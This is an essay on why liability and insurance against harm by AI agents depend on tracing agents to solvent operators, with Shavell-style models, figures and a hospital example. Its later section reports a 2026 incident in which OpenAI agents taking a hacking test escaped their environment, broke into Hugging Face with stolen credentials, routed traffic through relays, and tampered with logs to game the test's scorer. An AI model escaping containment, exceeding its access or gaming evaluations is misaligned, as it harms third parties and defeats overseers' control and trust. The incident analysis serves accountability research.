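# Traceable operators as a precondition for liability and insurance against AI catastrophe

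## Why does it matter for liability and insurance who runs an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little human direction. Agents make mistakes, and some people use them to do harm. Those who suffer the damage can usually recover money by claiming damages from the party responsible or by claiming on an insurance policy. Arguments by several legal scholars and AI governance researchers together imply that both depend on knowing who runs the agent. A court cannot order an unknown party to pay, and an insurer, on this view, cannot price a risk that it cannot attach to anybody. This is the reason for proposals to make agents traceable to a person or company.

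### The parties

Suppose a small firm sells appointment software to hospitals. It rents an AI agent from a large provider, and an employee tells the agent to install an update for every customer. The agent finds passwords that give it far more access than the task requires, uses them, and overwrites patient records at several hundred hospitals, including some that have never heard of the firm.

The provider is the developer, because it trained the agent's model. The firm is the deploying organisation, because it runs the agent. The employee who typed the instruction is the user, and the hospitals are the victims. The operator is whoever starts and controls an agent. That is usually the deploying organisation, as here, but a hobbyist running an agent on a home computer is also an operator.

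Writers define these roles differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines a deployer as an organisation that runs AI systems for users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the provider in the hospital case would be a deployer. The paper also mentions chains in which one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to someone else.

### What a damages claim has to prove

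The hospitals' claim would fall under tort law, which makes people pay for wrongs they do to others outside any contract. According to the University of Iowa's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a successful claimant shows that the defendant caused the losses. So the hospitals have to find a defendant before they can prove that it caused their losses.

If the claim is for negligence, the firm owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by leaving those passwords where the agent could reach them. The hospitals must also show that the damage would not have happened without that failure, and that they suffered a financial or physical loss. A textbook from the University of West Florida lists both requirements among the elements of negligence.

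Under strict liability, the duty to pay does not depend on how careful the defendant was. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* recounts that American law kept this rule for injuries by wild animals kept as pets even after negligence became the general standard in the 19th century. Someone mauled by a neighbour's tiger does not have to show that the cage was inadequate, but still has to know whose tiger it was.

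Which liability rule should apply to AI agents is still an open question. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) questions whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm, as it usually is, when the behaviour of these systems is so hard to predict.

An employer may also owe damages for what an employee does. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives the example of a driver who negligently causes a collision in a company car on company business. The employer ordinarily owes nothing for wrongs outside the scope of the job. This rule helps the hospitals because it lets them seek damages from a careless employee's firm, which probably has more money than the employee. Unlike the driver, the agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money of its own.

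Some scholars propose giving AI systems legal personhood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the danger that companies that profit from an AI system's actions might escape liability, while the people it injured pursue "empty remedies against assetless AI defendants". The paper adds that legislators could combine personhood with compulsory insurance, but they would have to substantially rebuild existing law.

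### Two kinds of insurance

An insurer takes a regular payment, the premium, and in return promises to bear a loss if it occurs. Liability insurance, also called third-party cover, covers what the insured owes to others. If the software firm has such a policy, its insurer pays the hospitals, up to the policy's limit, once somebody has established that the firm owes them something. First-party insurance covers the insured's own loss, whoever caused it. A hospital with this kind of policy has to show its insurer that it suffered a loss the policy covers, but it doesn't have to identify who was responsible.

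After paying a claim, an insurer can often take over its customer's right to pursue the party at fault, which is called subrogation. The hospital's insurer then has the same difficulty an uninsured hospital would have had, because it too needs somebody to sue.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes running commerce between agents on a blockchain. One of its models would require all agents to carry liability insurance. Insurers would base premiums on an agent's reputation, safety certifications and past performance. They would pay when harm occurs, then recover the money from the agent's sponsor or an auditor, if liable, or from a deposit the agent had posted. This kind of insurance depends on lasting identity, because an agent's reputation is useful to an insurer only if the agent cannot abandon it and return under a new name.

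Pricing by past conduct can also help counter moral hazard, which arises because customers have less reason to prevent a loss once the insurer bears it. An insurer can charge careless customers more than careful ones, but only if it can tell them apart.

### The argument in six premises

1. An AI agent cannot itself pay for the harm it does. The money has to come from a person or a company.
2. Somebody must trace the harm to a particular agent.
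3. Somebody must trace that agent to a legal person who answers for it.
4. That legal person must have assets, or insurance, out of which to pay.
5. Only if operators expect tracing to succeed and payment to follow does the prospect of paying give them a reason to be careful beforehand.
6. Only then, too, can an insurer charge each operator for the risk that its agents create.

Liability and insurance against harm by AI agents require a traceable operator. Victims may go uncompensated if nobody can identify which agent did the damage or who ran it, or if the operator is found but cannot pay.

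As stated, the last two premises look too strong. Expectation is a matter of degree, and an operator with an even chance of being found still has reason to fear liability. The premise about insurers fits liability cover much better than first-party cover, since a hospital's insurer can learn much about the risk from hospitals' past losses. The argument also leaves open when the operator must be traced. Either registration before the agent starts work or a police investigation a year after the damage would satisfy it.

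Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, raise a different doubt about the incentive. Even an operator that is known, solvent and within reach of the court may have chosen, instructed and supervised its agent with reasonable care and still had no practical way to foresee what the agent would do. They conclude that the law also needs ways of acting on the agents themselves, and propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans, which could hold property and lose it in court. This would weaken the premise that an agent cannot pay, but the company could pay only what it held, so there would still be a question of whether its assets could cover the harm.

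### Where the argument comes from

No single work set out all six premises, and the part about tracing came first. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that a unique identifier for each agent could help accountability by linking an action to the agent and to its user, developers and deployer. That year, Chan and colleagues wrote in *IDs for AI Systems* that an investigator "may not know whom to investigate" after an incident. They proposed an ID for each running instance of a system (roughly, one chat session) that would hold or link to facts such as the deployer's name and earlier incidents. They listed incident investigation and the allocation of liability among its uses.

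An ID of that sort need not lead to anyone a court can reach. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore treat the link to a legal person separately and call it identity binding. This means authenticating an identity, by checking that a person or company is who they claim to be, and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the way licence plates and registries associate cars with drivers. They stress that the identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it to authorised parties, for legal action for example, much as internet providers can share information about their customers in a criminal investigation. In some settings it might be enough to confirm that a real person is behind the agent.

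They also warn that people can strip identifying metadata from content and may be able to remove watermarks, that thieves can break into identity databases, and that weaker anonymity can endanger individuals and discourage whistleblowers. They therefore do not recommend binding for every use of agents.

A victim can use a licence plate to find a car's owner, but not to find out whether the owner can pay. The same is true of a record that identifies an AI agent's operator. Kolt proposed allocating liability among those who design, operate and use agents according to both their ability to prevent harm and their resources to remedy it. In the hospital case these two tests may point to different defendants, because the firm controlled the passwords and the provider has the money.

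Later writers have widened the demand for identification. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" and argues that, for every act of an agent, the law should be able to establish which legal person the agent acts for, with what authority, and who is liable for how much. It calls for those answers as fast as the agent acts. That speed may make sense for contracts between agents, or for stopping an agent mid-attack. A claim for damages allows much more time, since a court can wait months while investigators work.

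### Why tracing can fail

The hospitals' technicians would find the accounts the agent used, its network traffic and the commands it ran. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), these traces identify neither the company that hosts the model nor the customer account behind the agent. The hosting company has logs that link every model call to an account, but it does not see what the agent does in the outside world and has no efficient way to pick out the relevant session among so many.

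Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses or creates AI agents risks liability and so, other things being equal, will want their agents' actions to remain hard to trace back to them. This applies to people who are merely worried about liability as well as to criminals. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

Chocron and colleagues concede, however, that existing methods of investigation, which combine platform records, server logs, financial trails and court orders, are sufficient for individual incidents. They worry about volume, since every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents could produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them. That is a serious problem for thousands of small frauds, but less obviously for a catastrophe, which would be a rare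 event with many investigators working on it. Chocron and colleagues' own method relies on the hosting company's logs, so it does not work for agents whose operators run the model entirely on their own machines.

### Compensation and care

According to Kolt, the main goals of liability for unsafe agents are to compensate the people harmed and to make those who develop and operate agents more cautious. The Congressional Research Service adds punishment as a purpose of tort law in general.

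Compensation and caution often occur together, as when a careless party pays its victim in full, but either can occur without the other. If the hospitals' own insurers cover the loss and nobody ever finds the firm, the hospitals are compensated but the firm learns that it can be careless without consequences. If the hospitals find the firm and bankrupt it, other small firms may become more careful, but the hospitals recover very little. So a claim that liability "works" without a traceable operator may be correct that victims get paid but wrong that the operator has a reason to take care.

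### How large is a catastrophe?

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, gives a usable threshold for catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a tracker of AI legislation, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or engaged in certain conduct without meaningful human oversight, including cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them. Property includes intangible property, which would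 plausibly cover patient records.

The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly has the same two figures. Illinois has since enacted its law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the law's definition virtually identical to California's.

California uses the threshold to decide which risks large developers must assess and report, and its rules cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The threshold does not determine who owes damages to whom. But it works equally well for measuring the size of a harm caused by an agent built on a smaller model.

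The hospital case could reach it fairly easily. If 250 hospitals each had property losses of a little over 4 million dollars, the total would exceed 1 billion. Suppose that the firm owns 2 million dollars and has no liability insurance. Lawyers would call it judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay the damages a court would award. Even if the hospitals identified the firm on the day of the damage and won on every point, they would recover about 0.2 per cent of their loss.

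## What does an operator expect to pay if it may not be found or may not have the money?

By the time a court bankrupts the software firm, the hospitals have lost their records. Liability could have protected them only by influencing the firm's earlier decision about whether to spend money on keeping those passwords out of the agent's reach. The firm would have weighed that spending against what it expected to pay if something went wrong, which depends on its chance of being traced and on what it owns.

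### When the harm is larger than the operator's assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the economics for accidents in general. In his model, someone engaged in a risky activity can make an accident less likely by taking care. Care has a cost, and each additional unit lowers the probability by less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, h.

The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the probability of an accident multiplied by h. Under strict liability, an operator that could pay for any accident would bear both costs, so it would choose that level by minimising its own total cost.

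Suppose that the operator owns y, which is less than h. A court can order it to pay h, but it will never pay more than y. It therefore weighs the cost of care against the probability of an accident multiplied by the smaller of h and y, written min(h, y). In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability exactly like one that leads to $30,000. The victims bear the other $70,000, which does not affect the person's decision.

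In the model, an operator under strict liability takes less care the fewer assets it has, and below a certain level of assets it takes none. It may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose. Similarly, a small company might sell an agent with access to thousands of hospital systems when a company with more to lose would not.

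The same limit gives people less reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with 30,000 dollars bought full cover against the 100,000 dollar liability, seven tenths of the premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay. This is one reason for proposals to make insurance compulsory or require minimum assets. Shavell (2005) later analysed both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

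### Adding the chance of escape

So far the victims always find whoever harmed them. In practice they often can't, and *The Unidentified Wrongdoer*, a law journal article, calls this one of the most challenging obstacles to enforcing tort law. Let q be the chance that victims trace the operator and hold it liable. (An operator can also escape because the evidence is weak or the claim comes too late, but those possibilities would lower q in the same way.) For each accident, the operator then expects to pay

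q × min(h, y).

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan combine the two problems in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. They point out that poor tracing reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, however large the harm, while limited assets cap the payment and so matter only when the harm exceeds the cap.

In the simplest version of the model, an operator that victims always find but that can pay only a tenth of the damages takes as much care as one that can pay in full but has a one in ten chance of being found. If an operator is both poor and hard to find, the two fractions multiply.

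Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that an accident would do 100 billion dollars of harm, that the operator owns 10 billion, and that a precaution would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution is worth 500 million dollars a year to society, which is 0.5 per cent of 100 billion. An operator that is certain to be traced can lose only the 10 billion it owns, so the precaution is worth 50 million a year to it. If the operator would be traced only one time in five, that falls to 10 million.

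| Operator's assets (dollars) | Chance of being traced | Expected payment per accident | Yearly value of the precaution to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion or more | certain | 100 billion | 500 million |
| 100 billion or more | 1 in 5 | 20 billion | 100 million |
| 10 billion | certain | 10 billion | 50 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 5 | 2 billion | 10 million |

Whether tracing changes what the operator does depends on the price of the precaution. If the precaution costs 30 million dollars a year, an operator with 10 billion dollars will buy it when it is certain to be traced, but not when the chance of being traced is one in five. If the precaution costs 200 million, the operator won't buy it even if its agent signs everything it does with the operator's name and address, although society would gain a net 300 million a year from the precaution.

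So tracing multiplies the operator's incentive to take precautions, but the operator's assets still limit it. The same precaution would be worth at most 10,000 dollars a year to the software firm, which has 2 million dollars. That might pay for a few days of a security consultant's time.

The operator also has too little reason to consider whether to run the agent at all. Even with the precaution in place, the agent does 500 million dollars of expected harm a year, and an operator with 10 billion dollars can expect to pay at most 50 million of that. If the agent earns 200 million a year, the operator will keep it running, even though the expected harm exceeds the earnings.

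Tracing improves incentives much more when the potential harm is smaller. Suppose the accident would do $1 billion of damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, and the operator still owns $10 billion. If the operator has a one in five chance of being traced, the precaution is worth $1 million a year to it. If it is certain to be traced, the precaution is worth $5 million a year, the same as its value to society. Better tracing could therefore fully correct the incentives of a well-funded company whose agent might do a billion dollars of damage, but it could correct only a small part of the problem if the agent might do a hundred times as much.

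### Precautions that limit the damage

The precaution in the example makes an accident less likely. Many safeguards for AI agents, such as an automatic shut-off or a limit on how many systems an agent can reach, instead reduce the damage once something has gone wrong.

Limited assets can remove any incentive to take precautions that reduce the size of a catastrophe but not its probability. Suppose a shut-off would cut the harm from 100 billion dollars to 50 billion and leave the yearly probability at 1 per cent. It would be worth 500 million a year to society, the same as the earlier precaution. But an operator with 10 billion would lose all of it in either case, so the shut-off would save it no money. Better tracing would not change this, because the saving is zero however likely the operator is to be found.

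The incentive returns only if the safeguard can reduce the harm to less than the operator owns. Suppose a stricter limit on the agent's access would reduce the harm to 2 billion dollars and cost 50 million a year. An operator that has 10 billion and is certain to be traced would save 80 million a year in expected payments, so it would pay for the limit. With only a one in five chance of being traced, it would save 16 million a year, so it would not pay for the limit.

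Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove a more general version of this. If an operator has only just enough money to make proper care worthwhile when it is certain to be traced, even a small chance of not being traced can lead it to take no care at all. I expect such safeguards to matter a great deal for agents, because an agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of systems before anybody notices.

Possible bankruptcy also gives an operator a reason to spend more on care. Victims cannot take money it has already spent, so it gets its care at a discount. Dari-Mattiacci and DeGeest (2003), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that this can even lead to excessive care, but only where the precaution makes accidents less likely. For rare catastrophes the discount is tiny. An operator that spends 10 million dollars on care and has a 1 per cent chance of going bankrupt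 gets a discount of at most 100,000 dollars.

### Multiplying the damages

Courts could make up for the careless operators they fail to catch by making those they do catch pay more. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They multiply the harm by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer is held liable. An operator with a one in five chance of being traced would therefore owe 5 billion dollars for a harm of 1 billion. Its expected payment is 1 billion, which gives it as much reason to be careful as if victims always found it.

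The multiplier works only if the operator can pay the larger award. Once h/q exceeds y, a traced operator pays everything it has, so the expected payment cannot exceed min(h, qy). For an operator with 10 billion dollars and a one in five chance of being traced, the expected payment equals the harm for harms of up to 2 billion. For a harm of 5 billion, the court would have to award 25 billion, but the victims could collect only 10 billion. The expected payment would be 2 billion, more than the 1 billion without a multiplier but still less than half the harm.

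For a harm of 100 billion, the court would award 500 billion, but the operator would still pay only 10 billion, and the precaution would still be worth only 10 million a year to it. Better tracing has an advantage over multiplied damages here because it raises the expected payment even when the operator cannot pay in full. Because a catastrophe can leave damages unpaid, some scholars want courts to impose punitive damages after near misses, when the operator still has money.

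A court would also have to estimate q, which is difficult when nobody knows how many incidents have gone untraced. American law leaves limited room for large multipliers too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, which would make it hard to raise damages enough to offset a chance of being traced much below one in ten.

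In principle, a damages multiplier could give operators a reason to make themselves easy to find. An operator whose agent carried a reliable identifier would owe ordinary damages, while one that had hidden its connection to the agent would owe several times as much. But the multiplier would give little incentive to an operator that could not pay even the ordinary damages.

### Why negligence rules fail later

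As an operator's assets fall, strict liability stops motivating adequate care before negligence does. Care saves the operator more under negligence because it removes the duty to pay altogether, whereas under strict liability it only reduces the chance of having to pay.

In the example with 100 billion dollars of harm, an operator that has 10 billion and is certain to be traced will pay up to 50 million a year for the precaution under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, if courts regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, the operator will pay up to 100 million, because taking the precaution eliminates a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 billion. If the precaution costs 30 million, the operator will pay for it under strict liability only if it has at least 6 billion in assets, whereas under negligence 3 billion is enough.

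Shavell proves that this holds generally in his model, but he also notes a drawback of negligence. A careful operator pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care, so it can ignore them when deciding whether to run the agent. The victims of those accidents get nothing.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add a more damaging objection, which is that the victim must prove that carelessness caused the accident. In the example, half of the accidents would have happened even with the precaution. If courts can tell which half, a careless operator pays only for the others, and its expected loss falls from 100 million dollars a year to 50 million. The precaution would save the operator the same amount under strict liability, so negligence loses its advantage. Where care costs money, negligence can even produce less care than strict liability, a result that also appears in *On the Judgment Proof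 Problem*.

How much of negligence's advantage at low levels of assets survives for AI agents will depend on how courts handle causation. Logs may show which password an agent used, but they are less likely to show whether it would have found another way in if the firm had locked that password away. Negligence keeps most of its advantage if courts resolve such doubts in favour of victims, but many careless operators will pay nothing if victims have to prove that locking the password away would have stopped the agent.

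### Evidence from other dangerous industries

All this assumes that companies respond to expected payments roughly as the model predicts. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that studies of environmental liability provide strong evidence that companies do, and cites two.

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) found that small companies had multiplied in industries with long-term hazards. They interpreted this as a way of avoiding liability, since a small company has little for victims to seize. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas after a new insurance requirement made it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their production fell. Larger companies with better environmental records took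 over most of the lost production.

Boomhower's study is the better test because it follows one industry through a change in the rules. But part of the improvement came from careless companies leaving the industry rather than becoming careful. That fits Shavell's prediction that companies with little to lose will do too much risky activity. Damage from oil wells is also much more familiar than damage from AI agents, and a company that cannot imagine an accident will not respond much to the prospect of paying for it.

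The finding about small companies raises a difficulty for tracing because an operator can choose how much it owns. If the law made AI agents easy to trace, a company that had relied on anonymity could run its agents from a subsidiary with almost no assets. Investigators would find the subsidiary at once, but the victims would collect almost nothing. Courts sometimes, but not routinely, make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's wrongs, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

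### Could AI companies pay?

Trout asked whether the developers of the most advanced AI models could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure because it is about the most that insurers could cover, not as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but says it did not fund the research.

He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought it very plausible that the same bill would bankrupt many startups, at least for the next few years. His examples included Imbue, with yearly revenue below $10 million, and Cohere, with about $100 million. He thought Anthropic might avoid bankruptcy by raising more money, and he was unsure about OpenAI, which was losing billions and depended on its investors'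 patience.

He considered xAI safer, partly because Elon Musk backed it. That seems too generous, because shareholders do not ordinarily owe their company's debts. Musk's fortune would help victims only if he decided to put more of it into the company.

Trout's figures date from the first half of 2025, and the largest startups have since grown much larger. He put OpenAI's valuation at 300 billion dollars. Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026) that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion, up from 852 billion in March. Trout put Anthropic's valuation at about 60 billion dollars and its annualised revenue at about 2 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion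 by the end of July.

The four big technology companies have also become a less demanding test. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reports their combined investment plans for the year, which amount to about $20 billion every ten days.

A valuation of 1.4 trillion dollars does not mean that OpenAI could pay for a 1 trillion dollar catastrophe, because a court cannot seize a valuation. A valuation is the price of a share in the latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares. If OpenAI sells 30 billion dollars of new shares at that valuation, the company receives only about 2 per cent of the 1.4 trillion. Most of the rest is the estimated value of shares that belong to other people.

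Victims who win in court can seek payment from the company's own assets, such as cash, buildings and computers, but lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid from those first. Much of the remaining value lies in the company's models and staff. Trout notes that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could leave, and it's not obvious who would pay full price for a model that had just caused a catastrophe.

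OpenAI could instead sell new shares to pay the victims. At a valuation of 1.4 trillion dollars, it could raise 20 billion by selling about 1.4 per cent of the company. Even if the catastrophe wiped out nine tenths of its value, OpenAI would need to sell about 14 per cent. So it probably passes Trout's test now, provided investors believe that the company has a future and that no larger claims are coming. To pay damages of 100 billion after the same fall, it would have to sell about 71 per cent, and investors might reasonably refuse to buy.

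### What victims recover in a bankruptcy

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the Californian power company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment had started several deadly wildfires. It expected claims of more than 30 billion dollars. In its court filing, it listed about 71 billion dollars of assets and 52 billion of debts, not counting most of the wildfire claims. Its assets were largely power lines, pipes and plants, which it could hardly sell while supplying millions of people.

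PG&E left bankruptcy in 2020. Under its plan, it paid 11 billion dollars to insurers that had already compensated their customers and to investors who had bought such claims. It promised another 13.5 billion to a trust for fire victims, half in cash and half in PG&E shares. The trust began by paying 30 per cent of each approved claim and had raised the share to 60 per cent by 2023.

The victims therefore got much more than the hospitals would get from the software firm, but they waited years for part of what PG&E owed them. Payment in shares also made their compensation depend on the share price of the company that had burned down their homes. PG&E was a favourable case, because its customers had nowhere else to buy electricity and so it kept earning. An AI company's customers could switch to a competitor within days.

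### Is lack of money the main problem?

Trout concluded, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay the damages a court awards) is not the main reason AI developers take too little care. He had expected it to be. He attributes that view to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil and to his own earlier work. Most leading developers have assets that are large compared with $20 billion, and he thinks other pressures affect them at least as much.

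The most important of these is the race for market share. A company that delays a model to study a rare danger may fall behind, while competitors benefit from any safety research it publishes. Trout adds that founders tend to be overconfident, and that one company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, a harm that no company fully bears. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if they had to keep 20 billion dollars, or even 80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

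He is right to criticise the simple model for assuming that a company cares only about the assets it has now. Bankruptcy would also cost its owners all their future profits, so they could lose the company's whole valuation, even though victims cannot seize it. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a company worth 1.4 trillion dollars and has a yearly probability of 1 per cent. A precaution that halves that probability is worth 7 billion a year to the owners, far more than the 500 million it is worth to society when the harm is 100 billion. On these figures, such a company has plenty of reason to be careful if it expects victims to trace the accident to it.

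But the same company could also lose its value by falling behind its competitors. If the precaution slowed it enough to add one percentage point to its yearly chance of losing the race, and losing meant losing everything, the delay would cost its owners 14 billion dollars a year, twice what they gain from the precaution. Making the company hold more cash would not change this comparison much, which is roughly Trout's point.

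His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Both suggest that developers were doing too little, but they don't show why. A company that expected to pay only a fraction of the damage might have rushed its tests too. The thought experiment about Altman and Musk rests on intuition, as he admits.

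His conclusion does not weaken the case for his employer's business either. He argues that insurers can also correct several of the other problems, and he recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks.

The disagreement with Weil depends heavily on the size of the harm. At 20 billion dollars, Trout is probably right about the largest developers, and more clearly so in 2026 than when he wrote. A harm of several hundred billion dollars could exceed what even OpenAI could raise after a disaster, and judgment-proofness would again be a serious problem for companies that now look very rich.

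Shavell notes that fear of prison might also lead people to take care when the threat to their assets would not. Tracing can therefore deter even an individual with no money, an effect that the formula leaves out. It works less well against companies, which cannot be imprisoned. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million.

Trout's test also covers developers, but an agent's operator is often a much smaller company that rents somebody else's model. The software firm has 2 million dollars. It is not racing to build the world's most powerful AI and has no trillion-dollar valuation to protect, so Shavell's simple model is probably close to the truth for a company like that.

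## How were the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 traced to their operators?

The calculations for the software firm took the chance of being traced as given. In practice, that chance depends on which records survive and who will hand them over. An investigator usually starts from something the agent left in the victim's systems, then looks for the account behind it, and then for the person or company behind the account. Different organisations hold the records for each step.

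### From the victim's logs to a name

The hospitals' logs would show the network addresses the agent connected from. An internet provider or cloud company controls each address and normally knows which customer was using it at a given time. In the United States, victims can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the provider to identify the customer.

That customer may have had nothing to do with the attack, because an agent can relay its traffic through somebody else's computer. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they sent some requests through a stranger's application on the cloud service Modal and others through a website screenshot service. An investigator who follows the address reaches the owner of the relay, and then needs a record of who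 connected to it, which the relay may not have kept.

The logs would also show which credentials (passwords or access tokens) the agent used, and the company that issued a credential knows whose account it belongs to. But the agents at Hugging Face used credentials that belonged to its users and were already exposed on the internet, including 14 from a single public dataset. Tracing those credentials leads to the users they were stolen from. A stolen credential can still be useful as evidence, since it may turn up among the thief's files.

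Sometimes the agent leaves a message or a file. If this carries an identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed, the investigator may be able to skip several steps, but the operator can often remove the identifier beforehand.

If the trail leads to a rented server that ran the agent's software, traffic records may show that the software was calling a model at an AI company. The company's logs may show what the agent was told and what it tried to do. They also link each call to a customer account, but the investigator needs something to search for, such as an exact time or an odd file name.

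If an operator runs the model on its own hardware, no AI company has such logs. Hugging Face ran a model this way during its investigation. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download, and ran it on Hugging Face's machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. An attacker who ran a downloaded model would have the same privacy.

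The last step is to link the account to a legal person. The AI company will usually have an email address and payment details, and the bank that issued the payment card has normally checked its customer's identity. But a stolen card leads to another victim, and a shell company may lead to someone who was paid to sign a form. Identity binding would make this step more reliable, but it wouldn't help an investigator who can't trace the activity past the relay.

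Records also expire. Amazon's cloud service keeps its default activity history for 90 days. A victim that learns of an intrusion after that may find the evidence gone, even if every company involved is willing to help.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, according to a timeline by Dubach, and announced the breach on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face said an autonomous AI agent was responsible and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. It also did not know which model powered the agent, although it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, a figure given in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

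On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruders were its own agents. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym when they escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI ran it and went looking for material that would help them pass.

Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems. This activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nobody connected the two. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1, where agents had been storing files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again.

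Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its response to the breach. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. Both companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI's own records linked the attack to OpenAI, and Hugging Face's evidence confirmed the link. Hugging Face had two good leads, and with police help either might eventually have led to OpenAI without OpenAI's cooperation. But an attacker trying to hide would have been less likely to leave its own server's name behind.

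OpenAI's discovery also depended partly on chance. If its agents had stopped misbehaving on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July. OpenAI had earlier opportunities to make the discovery, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious scanning of its network to ExploitGym and decided that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server, and they shut it down, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages agents were exchanging. If OpenAI had put these facts together, it might have suspected its own agents as soon as it read Hugging Face's announcement.

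Tracing the harm to a particular agent is harder than tracing it to OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised exchange of messages. Many of the test environments shared one credential for the internal server, so the credential alone could not identify which agent had used it. This hardly matters for a damages claim because OpenAI ran all the agents, but it would matter a great deal if they had belonged to 50 different customers.

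Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored the test. Agents that can alter logs could also spoil the evidence for a court.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking OpenAI's account. Greenblatt and two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, before OpenAI made the link. The match between OpenAI's records and Hugging Face's is a better check on the link, because the two companies collected them separately.

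The damage was well short of a catastrophe. The agents ran code on 41 of the worker machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

### The other incidents

Several other incidents came to light after the one at Hugging Face, most of them much more slowly.

| Incident | When it happened | When the victim or the public learned of the link | Delay |
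|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (public) | 7 days from the end of the intrusion |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September (government) | 84 days |
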